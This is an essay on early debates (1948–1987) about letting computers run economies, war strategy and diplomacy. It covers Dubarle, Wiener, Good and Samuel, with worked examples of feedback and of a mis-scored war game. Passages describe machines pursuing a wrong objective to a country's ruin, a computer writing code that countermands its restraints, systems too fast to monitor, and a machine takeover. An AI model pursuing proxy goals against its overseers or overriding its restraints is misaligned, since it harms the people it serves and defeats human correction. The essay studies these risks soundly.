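# Early arguments about handing economic planning, military strategy and diplomacy to computers

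## What would it mean to hand national decisions to computers?

From the late 1940s to the late 1980s, mathematicians, economists, soldiers, novelists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argued over how much of a government's work computers should do. Hardly anyone objected to using them for routine work such as adding up tax receipts. The dispute was about whether computers should decide what an economy should produce and how a country should fight or avoid a war, or predict what a rival government was about to do. Some people hoped machines would choose better than politicians. Others feared that a country would come to rely on machines for the choices on which its survival depended, and then be unable to stop.

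On 20 November 1970, the popular American magazine *Life* published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. Late in the article, Darrach passed on three predictions about government. Fiscal planners would gradually give computers "nearly complete control" of the national economy, and perhaps of the world's. The Department of Defense might have to surrender the direction of military policy to machines that plan strategy and tactics. Diplomats would in time "abdicate judgment" to computers that forecast Russian policy by simulating the entire Soviet state, along with the personalities (or the computers) in power there.

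In these predictions, officials hand decisions to machines voluntarily, and the reasons he gave are mundane. Planners would do so because the economy had grown too complicated for them, and the Pentagon would do so to improve efficiency, cut costs and react faster. Darrach then asked what guarantee people would have that the machines would always consider human interests. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the most quoted person in the piece, answered that there was none unless people provided it. He added that this would be hard, since people had never managed to guarantee that their own decisions served their own interests.

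### How far can the Life article be trusted?

Darrach can't be trusted very far on details. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and credited a famous proof about computers to "Ronald" Turing instead of Alan Turing. He also didn't name the person behind any of the three predictions. He attributed the economic one to "Artificial Intelligence experts" and the diplomatic one to "the scientists", and gave no source for the military one.

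Darrach's description of the robot can be checked against other sources. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera on top, and a computer in another room controlled it by radio. Darrach described it rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into one room after another until it found a block on a platform, then pushing a ramp into place, driving up and shoving the block off. He was right that it could use a ramp this way, as SRI's pictures from October 1969, reproduced on the robot-history page *1967*, show. His figure for its speed is doubtful. In *Shakey*, a retrospective that two of the robot's builders helped to write, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall that it worked "slowly and laboriously" and probably never covered one kilometre in its whole career. At four miles an hour, it would have covered that distance in under ten minutes.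 They write that Darrach, who had called the robot a person, "seemed to hyperventilate a bit".

People mostly remember Darrach's article for quoting Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", so by 1978 at the latest. Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him, and the historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier both record his denial. The other evidence is mixed. The trade magazine Electronics (1967) reported that Minsky generally avoided even the word "robot" because it sounded like science fiction, and American Heritage (2001) quotes him in 1967 giving the field "a generation". But American Heritage also has him remarking that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", and Darrach printed a similar line. Minsky did talk this way at least sometimes, but it is probably no longer possible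 to establish whether he gave those particular dates.

Other researchers of the time made similar forecasts. Some told Darrach they needed 15 years, and Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, had also named 1985 as the year by which machines would do any work a man can do. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* includes a 1959 guess by the mathematician I. J. Good that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a date between 1972 and 1989. All of those dates passed without such a machine. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

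Darrach is a reasonable guide to what people who built computers were worrying about, but a poor one to what the machines could do. Their worry doesn't depend on the timetable, because a government can hand a decision to a program without general intelligence, such as one that fires missiles when a radar screen lights up.

### Programs, models, objectives and feedback

Shakey helps explain the vocabulary because every part of it was simple. A *program* is a set of instructions that a computer follows. Darrach gave the example of a computer that can add one and one without having the answer stored, because somebody has given it the rules of addition.

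Shakey's programs worked on a *model*, a set of equations or rules that stands in for part of the world. The model was a list of logical statements, such as that the robot was at certain coordinates, that a door was open or that a box was in room two. A planning program called STRIPS described each action by what had to be true before it, what it would make false and what it would make true. Before the robot moved, STRIPS could combine these descriptions to find a series of actions leading from the present state of the rooms to the desired one. Running a model forward to see what it predicts is called *simulation*. In Darrach's account, diplomats would simulate the Soviet Union rather than half a dozen rooms and some painted blocks.

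An *objective* is the quantity or scoring rule that designers set a machine to maximize or minimize. When Shakey planned a route, the objective was distance, and its search method found the shortest path on its map. *Feedback* means using the measured result of one action to correct the next. Shakey estimated its position from the turning of its motors, and the errors accumulated. Its builders therefore installed dark baseboards that the camera could detect, and the program used them to correct the estimate. Another program checked whether each step of a plan had worked and made a new plan if it hadn't. Kuipers and colleagues regard this as critically important, because a planner that only prints out its plan gets no information about changes such as a moved box.

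Now put a country in place of the rooms. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that unemployment stands at 7 percent and a treasury wants it at 4. The treasury's model says that extra public spending worth 1 percent of national income lowers unemployment by half a point. The objective is to make the gap as small as possible, so the program orders 6 percent. But the model is wrong, and the true effect is only 0.3 of a point. Unemployment falls by 1.8 points, to 5.2 percent. Without feedback the matter ends there. With feedback, the program measures the remaining gap of 1.2 points, orders another 2.4 percent, gets unemployment down to about 4.5 percent, and carries on. The rule is

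new gap = old gap × (1 − true effect ÷ effect in the model)

and here each round leaves 40 percent of the gap. The program closes in on the target without anyone ever learning that the model was wrong. The same formula shows where this stops working. If the true effect is more than twice the one in the model, the bracket drops below −1, and every correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.

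### What the machines could do

The Ferranti Mark 1, a British computer of 1951, performed more than 800 operations a second. Edward Feigenbaum, later a leading AI researcher, did his thesis work in the late 1950s on an IBM 650, which performed at most 2,500 operations a second and held 20,000 digits. The program, the data and the software that interpreted the programming language all had to fit in that space. The largest machine the Shakey group could have bought from the manufacturer DEC in 1966 performed 250,000 additions a second and had about 150 kilobytes of memory.

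According to Darrach, the largest standard computer on the market in 1970 held 36 million bits, or 4.5 megabytes, in a six-foot cube. Turing had once estimated how much memory a machine would need to have a good chance of passing for a human being in the year 2000. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the figure as a billion bits, nearly thirty times what the 1970 computer held. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 far exceeded that estimate, with about two gigabytes of memory and a peak speed near two billion operations a second, more than two million times the speed of the Ferranti, but no machine of 1985 could pass for a person in open conversation.

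Computers' speed and memory were far ahead of anything resembling judgment. Shakey could handle about 100 words of written English. Ross Quillian, who pledges his loyalty to intelligent life "no matter in what medium" at the end of Darrach's article, had demonstrated a language program with a vocabulary of 20 words, because no more would fit. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, describes programs confined to "toy" domains such as games and test puzzles, at a time when solving a tiny problem was an enormous achievement. By the mid-1980s companies were buying expert systems, programs that answer questions in one narrow field using rules taken from specialists. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Japan's plan for a new generation of intelligent computers had very dim prospects of full success if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

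Early computers were extremely good at arithmetic. They could solve the equations of an economic model, or track aircraft on radar, faster than any staff of clerks. This was enough to make delegating national decisions to them a practical question decades before machines had broader humanlike abilities.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation here means letting a machine's output settle a decision, as opposed to informing the person who settles it. It comes in degrees:

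- The machine informs. A fuel gauge shows a quarter of a tank, and the driver decides whether to stop.
- The machine recommends. A route planner proposes the motorway, and the driver takes it or doesn't.
- The machine decides unless overruled. A thermostat runs the heating all winter, and nobody touches it until a room feels wrong.
- The machine acts before anyone can overrule it. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, and the driver's opinion comes later.

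The time available often determines how much of a decision is handed to the computer. Officials have months to object to an economic plan but only minutes to respond to a missile in flight, so a general who automates for speed is moving toward the level of the airbag, whether or not he intends to. Darrach's economic prediction, with its "nearly complete control", is at the level of the thermostat. In his diplomatic prediction, a computer that forecasts Soviet policy formally only informs people, like the fuel gauge, but Darrach expected diplomats to abdicate to it. A computer that only makes recommendations on paper is making the decisions in practice if no minister ever rejects them.

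### Three different fears

People disliked the idea of governing by computer for at least three different reasons. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article for *Fortune*, opened with the old fear that human inventions might overwhelm their makers, and cited both the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. These stories describe separate problems. The apprentice's broom does exactly what it was told and keeps going until the house floods, while the monster turns on its maker.

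One fear is that the machine will make mistakes because its data or model is wrong or a circuit fails. The treasury program that used a figure of half a point when the true figure was 0.3 is a mild example. Testing, better measurements and feedback all help prevent such errors.

Another is that the machine pursues the wrong objective. If the treasury's program scores itself only on unemployment and ignores prices, it may spend until money loses its value and still score well. More speed and a more accurate model make this worse, because they let the program reach the wrong target sooner. Darrach went further and imagined a supercomputer that is programmed to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but then writes a program countermanding those instructions. He thought this would require no malice, only "computer creativity overcoming external restraints".

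The remaining fear is that people may stop judging for themselves, even if the machine is accurate and has the right objective. After ten good years, nobody at the treasury might be able to draw up a budget without the program, and the minister might sign whatever it produces. The usual protection against errors and bad objectives is to have a person make the final decision, but a person who has stopped thinking won't catch either.

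Darrach raised three different fears within a page. He began with people's dependence on machines, then asked for a guarantee that machines would consider human interests, which is a question about their objectives. He then observed that future computers might be too complex to monitor, a concern at least partly about catching errors. Minsky's remark that switching off a system that runs a country would be like cutting off the country's food supply is also about dependence. Answering one of these worries often does not resolve the others, and in much of the argument between 1948 and 1987, people answered fears that their opponents did not hold.

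### Chronology, 1948–1987

- 1948: Norbert Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*, on control and communication in animals and machines. The French friar Dominique Dubarle, reviewing it, imagines a machine that governs.
- 1950: Wiener warns a general audience in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Isaac Asimov publishes "The Evitable Conflict", a story in which machines run the world economy.
- 1956: A summer conference at Dartmouth College launches AI as a field.
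- 1960: Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, publishes *On Thermonuclear War*.
- 1961: Robert McNamara becomes US Secretary of Defense and brings RAND's methods of calculation into the Pentagon.
- 1964: Burck asks *Fortune*'s readers whether the computer will outwit man.
- 1965: SRI proposes "intelligent automata" for military reconnaissance, the project that produces Shakey.
- 1970: *Life* prints Darrach's article.
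- 1971: Chile's government invites the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help it manage nationalised industry by computer. A coup ends the project in 1973.
- 1973: James Lighthill's report to Britain's Science Research Council finds that AI has not delivered what its researchers promised. Shakey gives its last public demonstration.
- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, publishes *Computer Power and Human Reason*.
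- 1979: A training scenario running on American air-defence computers shows officers a Soviet missile attack that is not happening.
- 1983: The Pentagon starts the Strategic Computing Initiative, which pays for military uses of AI.
- 1987: David Bellin and Gary Chapman publish the collection *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*

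## Who first imagined a governing machine?

The phrase "governing machine" (*machine à gouverner*) comes from Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a passion for logic, who wrote about science for the Paris newspaper *Le Monde*. On 28 December 1948 the paper ran his review of *Cybernetics*, by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, published about two months earlier. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the review in full. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010), a history of the review and its reception, finds that there were almost no true computers in the world at the end of 1948, and none in France.

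### From anti-aircraft guns to the state

Dubarle began by noting that calculating machines could already work out the path of an artillery shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled person needed at least two days. He thought this was probably more important than the atomic bomb.

He then placed the calculators in a larger class of machines, several of which nobody had built yet. These included a device to read print aloud to blind people, a machine to search the world's libraries for everything on a given question, another to run a postal cheque office, and one to play chess without ever missing a mate in three moves. Anti-aircraft batteries already used a machine of this class, which estimated where an aircraft would be a moment later from its type, its recent course and the fact that the pilot knew he was under fire.

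Dubarle wrote that all these machines gather data, work methodically on a set problem until they solve it, and carry out the solution if necessary. Their results could be decisions just as well as knowledge. He treated the step from informing people to acting for them as a small one, and most of the later argument was about that step.

Dubarle then turned to government. Some human affairs, such as economic life and shifts of public opinion, seemed to him to show statistical regularities. A machine might therefore collect information on production and markets, combine it with what is known of average human psychology, and work out how the situation would most probably develop. He asked whether one could also conceive of a state apparatus covering all political decisions, either in a world of many states or under a single world government. He thought the second case looked much simpler. He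 suggested that such a machine might one day make up for the "now patent inadequacy" of politicians and their usual institutions, but he did not claim to know whether it would do so for good or ill.

Dubarle saw an obvious objection. Human affairs don't come in exact figures, so a governing machine would have to reason with probabilities. He answered that the anti-aircraft predictor already did this. To show that a machine could also pick the best decision once it had a forecast, he pointed to chess. The comparison rests on John von Neumann's game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. On this view, governing is a game with a fairly large number of leading players, a great deal of data, and rules that nobody has fully written down.

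These two examples are weaker evidence than Dubarle suggested. A pilot under fire has a few seconds and a heavy aircraft, so he can't physically do most of what he might want to. In chess, the rules stay fixed and both players see the whole board. A finance minister has to work with incomplete information, under rules that can change, and predict people whose actions are less constrained than the pilot's.

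But if the machine worked, the state would be the shrewdest player in every part of the game and the only one coordinating all the separate decisions. Dubarle concluded that it could force any other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. To use invented figures, a steel firm might expect to earn 10 million francs by following its own plans and 4 million by following the state's. A state that had calculated what every bank, supplier and customer would do could steer credit and coal elsewhere until the firm's own plans would lose it 20 million. The firm would then take the 4 million, without any police involvement or lawbreaking. Dubarle stressed that the state would get its way just by playing the game, without violence from outside it.

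The worry here is that an accurate machine that does exactly what its owner wants would leave everyone else subject to the owner's decisions. This differs from the worry that a machine will make errors, pursue the wrong objective or lead people to stop thinking.

### Why the machine would have to wait

Dubarle thought the governing machine was "perhaps fortunately" not for the near future. One of his two reasons was the volume of information that somebody would have to collect and process quickly. This is an engineering problem that faster computers would help with.

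The other was that forecasts about people are unstable. The rules of the human game are incomplete, and they change over time, partly because play creates new situations and partly because the players react to each result. Faster computers don't obviously help with that. The treasury program assumed that each extra 1 percent of national income would cut unemployment by half a point. The actual cut was only 0.3, but feedback could correct the error because the figure stayed at 0.3 while the program adjusted. Suppose instead that firms notice the pattern after the first round, expect more spending to follow, and raise their prices instead of hiring. The effect drops to 0.1, and the second order, for 2.4 percent, closes less than a quarter of a point of the remaining gap instead of almost three quarters. By the third round, firms may have learned something else, and the effect may change again.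 In the 1970s, economists made a version of this argument against their own models.

Dubarle's example was the American presidential election held the month before. The Gallup poll had forecast that President Truman would lose, and he won. This is a decent example of how fast opinion can move, but it doesn't quite show people reacting to a forecast, which is what Dubarle needed. A poll can fail without any such reaction, because voters change their minds after the last interview or because the pollsters asked the wrong sample of people.

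Dubarle then asked what would make the game stable enough to calculate, and found only two conditions. Either most players must know so little about what is going on that informed players can exploit them, and perhaps organise ways to keep them unaware, or people must be willing to leave decisions to one or a few leaders, giving them arbitrary privileges to keep the game steady. He called this a "hard lesson" of cold mathematics. He thought his century faced a choice between endless turbulence and a political Leviathan that would make Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state look like a pleasant joke. He expected the Leviathan to lead to a world city in which deliberate injustice was the only possible basis for the "statistical happiness of the masses". He advised the teams building cybernetics to hire some serious anthropologists, and perhaps a philosopher.

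Dubarle didn't derive the lesson mathematically, and he introduced his two conditions with "as far as one can judge." He also left out an important case, in which a plan is stable among people who understand it completely because none of them would gain by departing from it. Drivers, for example, know exactly how traffic lights work and still stop at red because driving through would be dangerous for them too. Dubarle could fairly reply that taxes and wages are different, since somebody nearly always gains by departing from the plan. The dispute therefore depends on how much of government consists of problems in which people's interests mostly agree, which he didn't discuss.

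### Why Paris?

The French could react quickly to *Cybernetics* because it came out in France at the same time as in the United States, though only in English. According to Triclot, Wiener came to France in the spring of 1947 for a mathematics congress in Nancy. In Paris, Enrique Freymann of the publishing house Hermann persuaded him to write a general book, which he had always refused to do. Wiener wrote it that summer in Mexico. MIT's press then tried to recover the rights, and the two publishers agreed on a joint release. *Time* magazine's article on the book appeared one day before Dubarle's.

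Triclot looks to Louis Couffignal to help explain why a French reader went straight from calculating machines to government. Couffignal ran the mechanical calculation laboratory at the Institut Blaise Pascal, a state research institute founded in 1946. He toured the American computer projects and came home convinced that their approach was wrong. He wanted to organise his machine like an office of human calculators, with several parts of the job done at once. He believed that good organisation would let him do without a large electronic memory, which no engineer had yet managed to build well. His design also had no stored program and could not choose its next step based on the last result. It failed, and the project stopped in 1952.

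Dubarle probably knew of this work. The postal cheque machine and the library machine in his list match an article Couffignal published in February 1948, while the reading device, the anti-aircraft predictor and the chess player come from Wiener's book. If a calculating machine is a mechanical office, a governing machine is one on the scale of a ministry. Triclot argues that Dubarle influenced French thinking about computers in turn, and that his idea, without its nightmarish side, became one of the main French definitions of the computer. Americans tended to think of cybernetics in terms of signals, but in France it became a science of control and action, close to the management methods that planners and executives were adopting, and the computer became a tool for running organisations. Dubarle missed what now seems the decisive idea, that a single machine can do any calculation with the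 right program.

Triclot has good evidence that the people involved knew each other. Dubarle and Couffignal both belonged to a society for cybernetics founded in 1950, as did Georges Guilbaud, who brought game theory to France. In the early 1960s Dubarle attended Guilbaud's seminar on the mathematics of political and strategic problems. It is harder to show that a newspaper review changed how any manager or engineer thought about computers. Couffignal had settled on his office-like design before Dubarle wrote about it.

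In September 1950 the Catholic-founded review *Esprit* devoted an issue to cybernetics. Its editor, Albert Béguin, treated the governing machine as a political threat and attacked a "race of technocrats" with no law except efficiency and statistics. Dubarle himself, writing in the same issue, retreated from the idea. He said that the means for scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it.

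### Wiener's answer

Most English readers know Dubarle's argument through Wiener (1950), who quoted the last third of the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and called it "very penetrating". His translation is loose. It omits economic phenomena from the affairs that a machine might manage, and it garbles the sentence about games with many players. Dubarle's machine takes account of the "mesures" that can be taken at a given moment, which Wiener translated as quantities that can be measured. The French word allows this, but here it more naturally means policy measures, in which case the machine compares policies as well as forecasting. Wiener also translated Dubarle's jibe about lovers of the "meilleur des mondes" as "the best of worlds", which loses the reference to the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

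Dubarle's main proof that a machine could forecast human behaviour came from Wiener's own line of work, since Wiener had designed prediction methods for anti-aircraft fire during the war, but it didn't persuade Wiener that a machine could run a society. He wrote that the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself and had less than a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. It could not yet cope with the enormous range of things people might do. He thought it could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had disappeared, and fortunately no such society existed.

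He thought the danger came from people. A person or a group could use such machines, which were helpless on their own, to increase their control over everyone else. Or leaders might govern without machines, using techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility "as if they had, in fact, been conceived mechanically". This fits well with Dubarle's two conditions. Both men thought that a machine could govern only after somebody had made the public easier to predict, and both expected a human ruler to do this.

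Wiener then made a bolder claim, that a sort of governing machine was already operating on both sides of the Cold War. He meant groups of officials who used game theory to make policy and worked like parts of a machine. He believed that the Russians had even improved on the American version by treating their opponents' fatigue as part of the game. He said the evidence for this was "rather in deed than in words", but didn't say which deeds. Stretching the term this far made his warning urgent when computers were still far too limited to govern, but it also made the warning hard to test, because almost any rigid bureaucracy would count. Wiener was happy to include bureaucracies. He wrote that it makes little difference whether people entrust their decisions to metal machines or to bureaus, armies and corporations, and that either kind will give wrong answers to people who ask it the wrong questions.

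Wiener revised the book in 1954, and the passage answering Dubarle includes at least one later addition, a reference to developments of the 1950s. He made larger changes elsewhere. In 1950 he had presented the book as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". The historian Steve Heims, in his introduction to a 1989 reprint, points out that the theme of the 1954 preface is different: the influence of statistical physics on modern thought. Wiener's original ending, which was also removed, had accused American generals and "merchant princes" of copying Soviet propaganda methods and had compared the FBI, as a political censor, to the Soviet secret police. Heims thinks the political climate may explain the change, since 1954 was the year of the hearings that branded the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a security risk, and a publisher might well have preferred a calmer book. He also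 says that Wiener was busy with other projects and had little interest in the revision. The later edition kept the warning that some group might use machines to control everyone else, but not the ending that had identified the groups Wiener suspected.

### Good's oracle

In 1962, fourteen years after Dubarle, the British mathematician I. J. Good was delighted by much the same prospect. His essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* started from the machine's own intelligence, which Dubarle had hardly considered. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, one with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more money, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a little extra. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.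 Good expected science to advance far faster from then on than it ever had.

Good thought such machines could make "useful political and economic suggestions". They would need to, because they would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease and unemployment by designing efficient robots. If their advice was sensible and they came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", humanity would at last have a working *deus ex machina*, the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot. Good was partly joking about the boxes, but he had noticed that people might follow a machine's advice because of how the machine looked, and this didn't bother him.

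He eventually wanted just one of these oracles, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines could hold a summit conference by satellite, and would "presumably" decide to connect themselves into a single machine. Good called this a possible route to world government. Within a few paragraphs, the machines go from making suggestions that a government could ignore to merging the two superpowers' most important assets on their own initiative. Dubarle had also thought that a single world government would suit the machine best, and he called the result worse than hell. Good barely touched on either of the difficulties that had worried his predecessors. He didn't ask whether people would change their behaviour once they knew what the oracle predicted, and he gave only one phrase, about the United Nations,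 to the question of who would control it.

He guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978, near the middle of the range he had given in 1959 for a useful artificial brain. In 1978 there was no oracle, and committees still ran the United Nations. He had admitted that he might be wrong, and that machines might only become very good at retrieving information and translating languages, and produce some uninspired music and poetry, but he thought they would probably do more.

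Good's scheme depends on the machines being "properly 'motivated'". The only objection to this that he answered was that a machine can have no motives because it feels no pleasure or pain, and he replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. But a homing missile pursues whatever target it is given, and two years earlier Wiener had published a paper on what could happen if people gave a machine the wrong goal.

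## Could an obedient machine ruin a country?

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959 and appeared in *Science* on 6 May 1960. In it, Wiener attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that wasn't put into it, which implies that people can always step in and change what the machine is doing. He thought machines could go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this made them both effective and dangerous. In his worst case, a machine destroys the country that built it by doing exactly what its instructions call for.

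His argument about war has four steps:

1. Machines that learn can outplay the people who programmed them. A checkers program at IBM did so after 10 to 20 hours of play.
2. Machines work faster than people can criticise them, so people may understand what a machine was doing only long after it has finished.
3. Governments may well use learning machines to decide when to fire nuclear weapons. These machines can't learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. They would have to learn from war games.
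4. If the rules for winning the war game differ from what the country wants, the machine will probably find a policy that wins on points and sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

The disaster comes from the scoring rules. Learning and speed matter because they keep people from seeing it coming or stopping it.

### How a machine learns to win

The simplest game-playing machine scores every legal move on such things as the number of pieces, their mobility and the squares they control, then plays the move with the highest score. The weights it gives these factors never change, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote a checkers program that also kept a record of past games and used it to work out which weights were most closely associated with winning.

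In *God and Golem, Inc.*, finished in August 1963, Wiener gives two possible sets of weights for a game-playing machine to use in scoring moves: 10 for command, 3 for mobility and 2 for pieces, or 9, 4 and 4. To take an invented example, suppose one move gains a unit of command, while another gains a unit of mobility and two pieces. With the first set of weights, the moves score 10 and 7, so the machine chooses the first move. With the second set, they score 9 and 12, so it chooses the second. Because learning changes the weights, the person who wrote the learning rule may not know which move the machine will prefer next week, but learning does not change the definition of winning.

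The checkers program was fairly weak evidence that machines would soon outperform generals. Wiener conceded that it was clumsy in the endgame and that chess programs were no better than amateurs. Samuel, by his own account, was no checkers expert when the program started beating him. According to *God and Golem*, he could beat it again after more instruction and practice, though Burck reported in 1964 that it "now consistently beats him". But Wiener's argument only required a machine whose choices its programmer hadn't worked out in advance.

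Wiener also had to explain why a war machine would need to learn from experience. Dubarle had based his governing machine on von Neumann's game theory, in which each player assumes that the other will make the best possible reply. Wiener thought this assumption worked for ticktacktoe but did not describe how real players or game-playing machines behave. He wrote that Admiral Nelson could be bold because he knew the continental navies were inexperienced. If Nelson had assumed a perfect enemy, he would have faced a long, indecisive war that he might have lost. Good players study what their opponents have done before, but there was no record of nuclear war between two armed powers to study.

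### A war game with the wrong score

Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a war game measures losses as a percentage of each side's cities, and scores a plan as

score = enemy losses − ½ × own losses

Plan A destroys 90 percent of the enemy's cities and loses 80 percent of the country's own. Plan B destroys 30 percent and loses 5. The machine gives the country's losses half weight, so it scores A at 90 − 40 = 50 and B at 30 − 2.5 = 27.5, and picks A. But the country gives its own losses double weight, which makes A worth 90 − 160 = −70 and B worth 30 − 10 = 20, so it would prefer B.

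Adding a few more options shows what happens when the machine improves, or when somebody tries to fix it:

| Option | Enemy losses | Own losses | Machine's score | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90 | 80 | 50 | −70 |
| Plan B | 30 | 5 | 27.5 | 20 |
| Plan C | 100 | 95 | 52.5 | −90 |
| Plan D | 60 | 50 | 35 | −40 |
| No war | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A faster machine that can examine more plans might find C, which beats A by 2.5 points and leaves almost nothing of the country. The country would much rather have peace than A or C, but peace gets the lowest score in the table.

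Wiener wrote in *God and Golem* that a war-game machine would pursue victory even if it meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers explicitly included survival in the definition of victory. Suppose they do so by forbidding any plan that would lose more than 50 percent of the country's cities. That rules out A and C. The machine then chooses D over B because D scores higher, at 35, and the country loses half its cities, the most the rule allows. The rule prevents extermination, but the machine still gives no weight to losses within the limit.

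Wiener probably overstated his case when he called a ruinous policy "more than likely" if the rules of the game didn't match the country's wishes. A score can be quite wrong and still produce the right decision. In the example, the machine ranks A above B only while the weight on own losses is below 0.8. If the programmers had set it at 0.9, less than half the country's true weight of 2, the machine would have chosen B from the whole table, as the country would. An error in the score does damage when it changes which plan ranks first. Nobody can tell from the formula alone whether it will, because that depends on which plans the machine finds.

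### Bottles, brooms and a monkey's paw

Wiener's everyday example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example isn't very convincing, since any owner who walked through the warehouse would see the bottles piling up. But it shows that a machine can ruin someone without being especially fast, if it gets far enough ahead of the information that reaches the person in charge.

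He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which people may have sound muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand, because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in. The factory owner likewise has a working off switch but doesn't know when to use it. People who ask whether they could switch off a dangerous machine therefore also need to ask whether they would know when to do it.

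*God and Golem* makes the same point in terms of feedback. If the designers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, people can't turn back when something looks wrong. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could grab when he saw a tree coming. A driver can see the tree, but in a nuclear war the first clear sign of a bad plan might be the destruction of the cities.

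Wiener's most famous illustration comes from "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A man acquires a talisman that grants three wishes and asks it for £200. An official from his son's factory then tells him that the machinery has killed the young man and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering £200 in consolation. The next wish brings the son back as a ghost, and the last one sends the ghost away. Wiener had been using the story for years. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, it appears in an essay he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, in which he warned that machines will do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". The editor wanted to combine the essay with an earlier draft, Wiener declined, and the newspaper didn't run it.

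In the 1960 article, Wiener drew a rule from such stories. If a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to interfere, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The stories don't fit the rule equally well. A holy man made the monkey's paw to prove that defying fate is folly, so it was designed to hurt its owners. Wiener also used the tale of a jinni who has sworn to kill whoever frees him from his jar. The story of the sorcerer's apprentice fits much better, because the broom has no intent to harm him.

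### The clever slave

Wiener then made a different argument, based on slavery. Slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and completely subservient, and Wiener thought these wishes conflict. He supposed that Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have dominated their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes. He argued that as machines became more efficient and worked at "a higher and higher psychological level", the machine takeover foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler would come closer.

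This argument is hard to reconcile with the war game, in which the country suffers because the machine is too obedient. It is also weaker, because the Greek philosopher had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener didn't explain where a machine would get any. A machine might be extremely good at working out how to win a war while its programmers alone decide what counts as winning.

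A more modest version of the argument still holds. A machine that can follow the spirit of an order has to interpret it, and the person who gave the order then depends on that interpretation. If a president tells such a machine to "defend the country", it has to decide for itself how many cities are worth losing. The president could write everything down instead, but then the machine would again be as literal-minded as the monkey's paw.

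### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints a passage in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that people haven't put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified.

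Samuel's reply is a good answer to the argument about the clever slave, which depends on the machine having a purpose of its own. It is a weak answer to the war game. A machine that maximizes enemy losses minus half of its own side's losses faithfully carries out the intention its programmer specified. But the programmer specified something other than what he wanted, and Samuel's reply doesn't distinguish between the two.

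Samuel and Wiener's disagreement about learning was mostly about words. Samuel's subsidiary intentions could include strategies that no programmer had thought of, which was all Wiener meant by originality. In *God and Golem*, Wiener accepted that Samuel had, in a sense, built in the program's skill. But he argued that Samuel couldn't have foreseen all its habits, or he would have had no difficulty beating it. That doesn't quite follow, since people who know exactly how an adding machine works will still lose to it at addition. Samuel gave Burck much the same explanation for his own defeats by the program. He said it used no information or techniques that were unavailable to people, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years.

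If Samuel was right about that, he had strengthened Wiener's point about speed, because an official with a few minutes to decide can't check reasoning that would take a person years to repeat, even if every step is unimaginative. Samuel told Burck that people would gain more control over such machines as they understood them better, but Wiener in effect replied that they might not understand them until after the war.

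Samuel also wrote that his opponents must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Some of his colleagues would have readily accepted the second view. Herbert Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell told Burck that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer. The war game example requires neither belief, since it holds even if people have free will and the machine has none.

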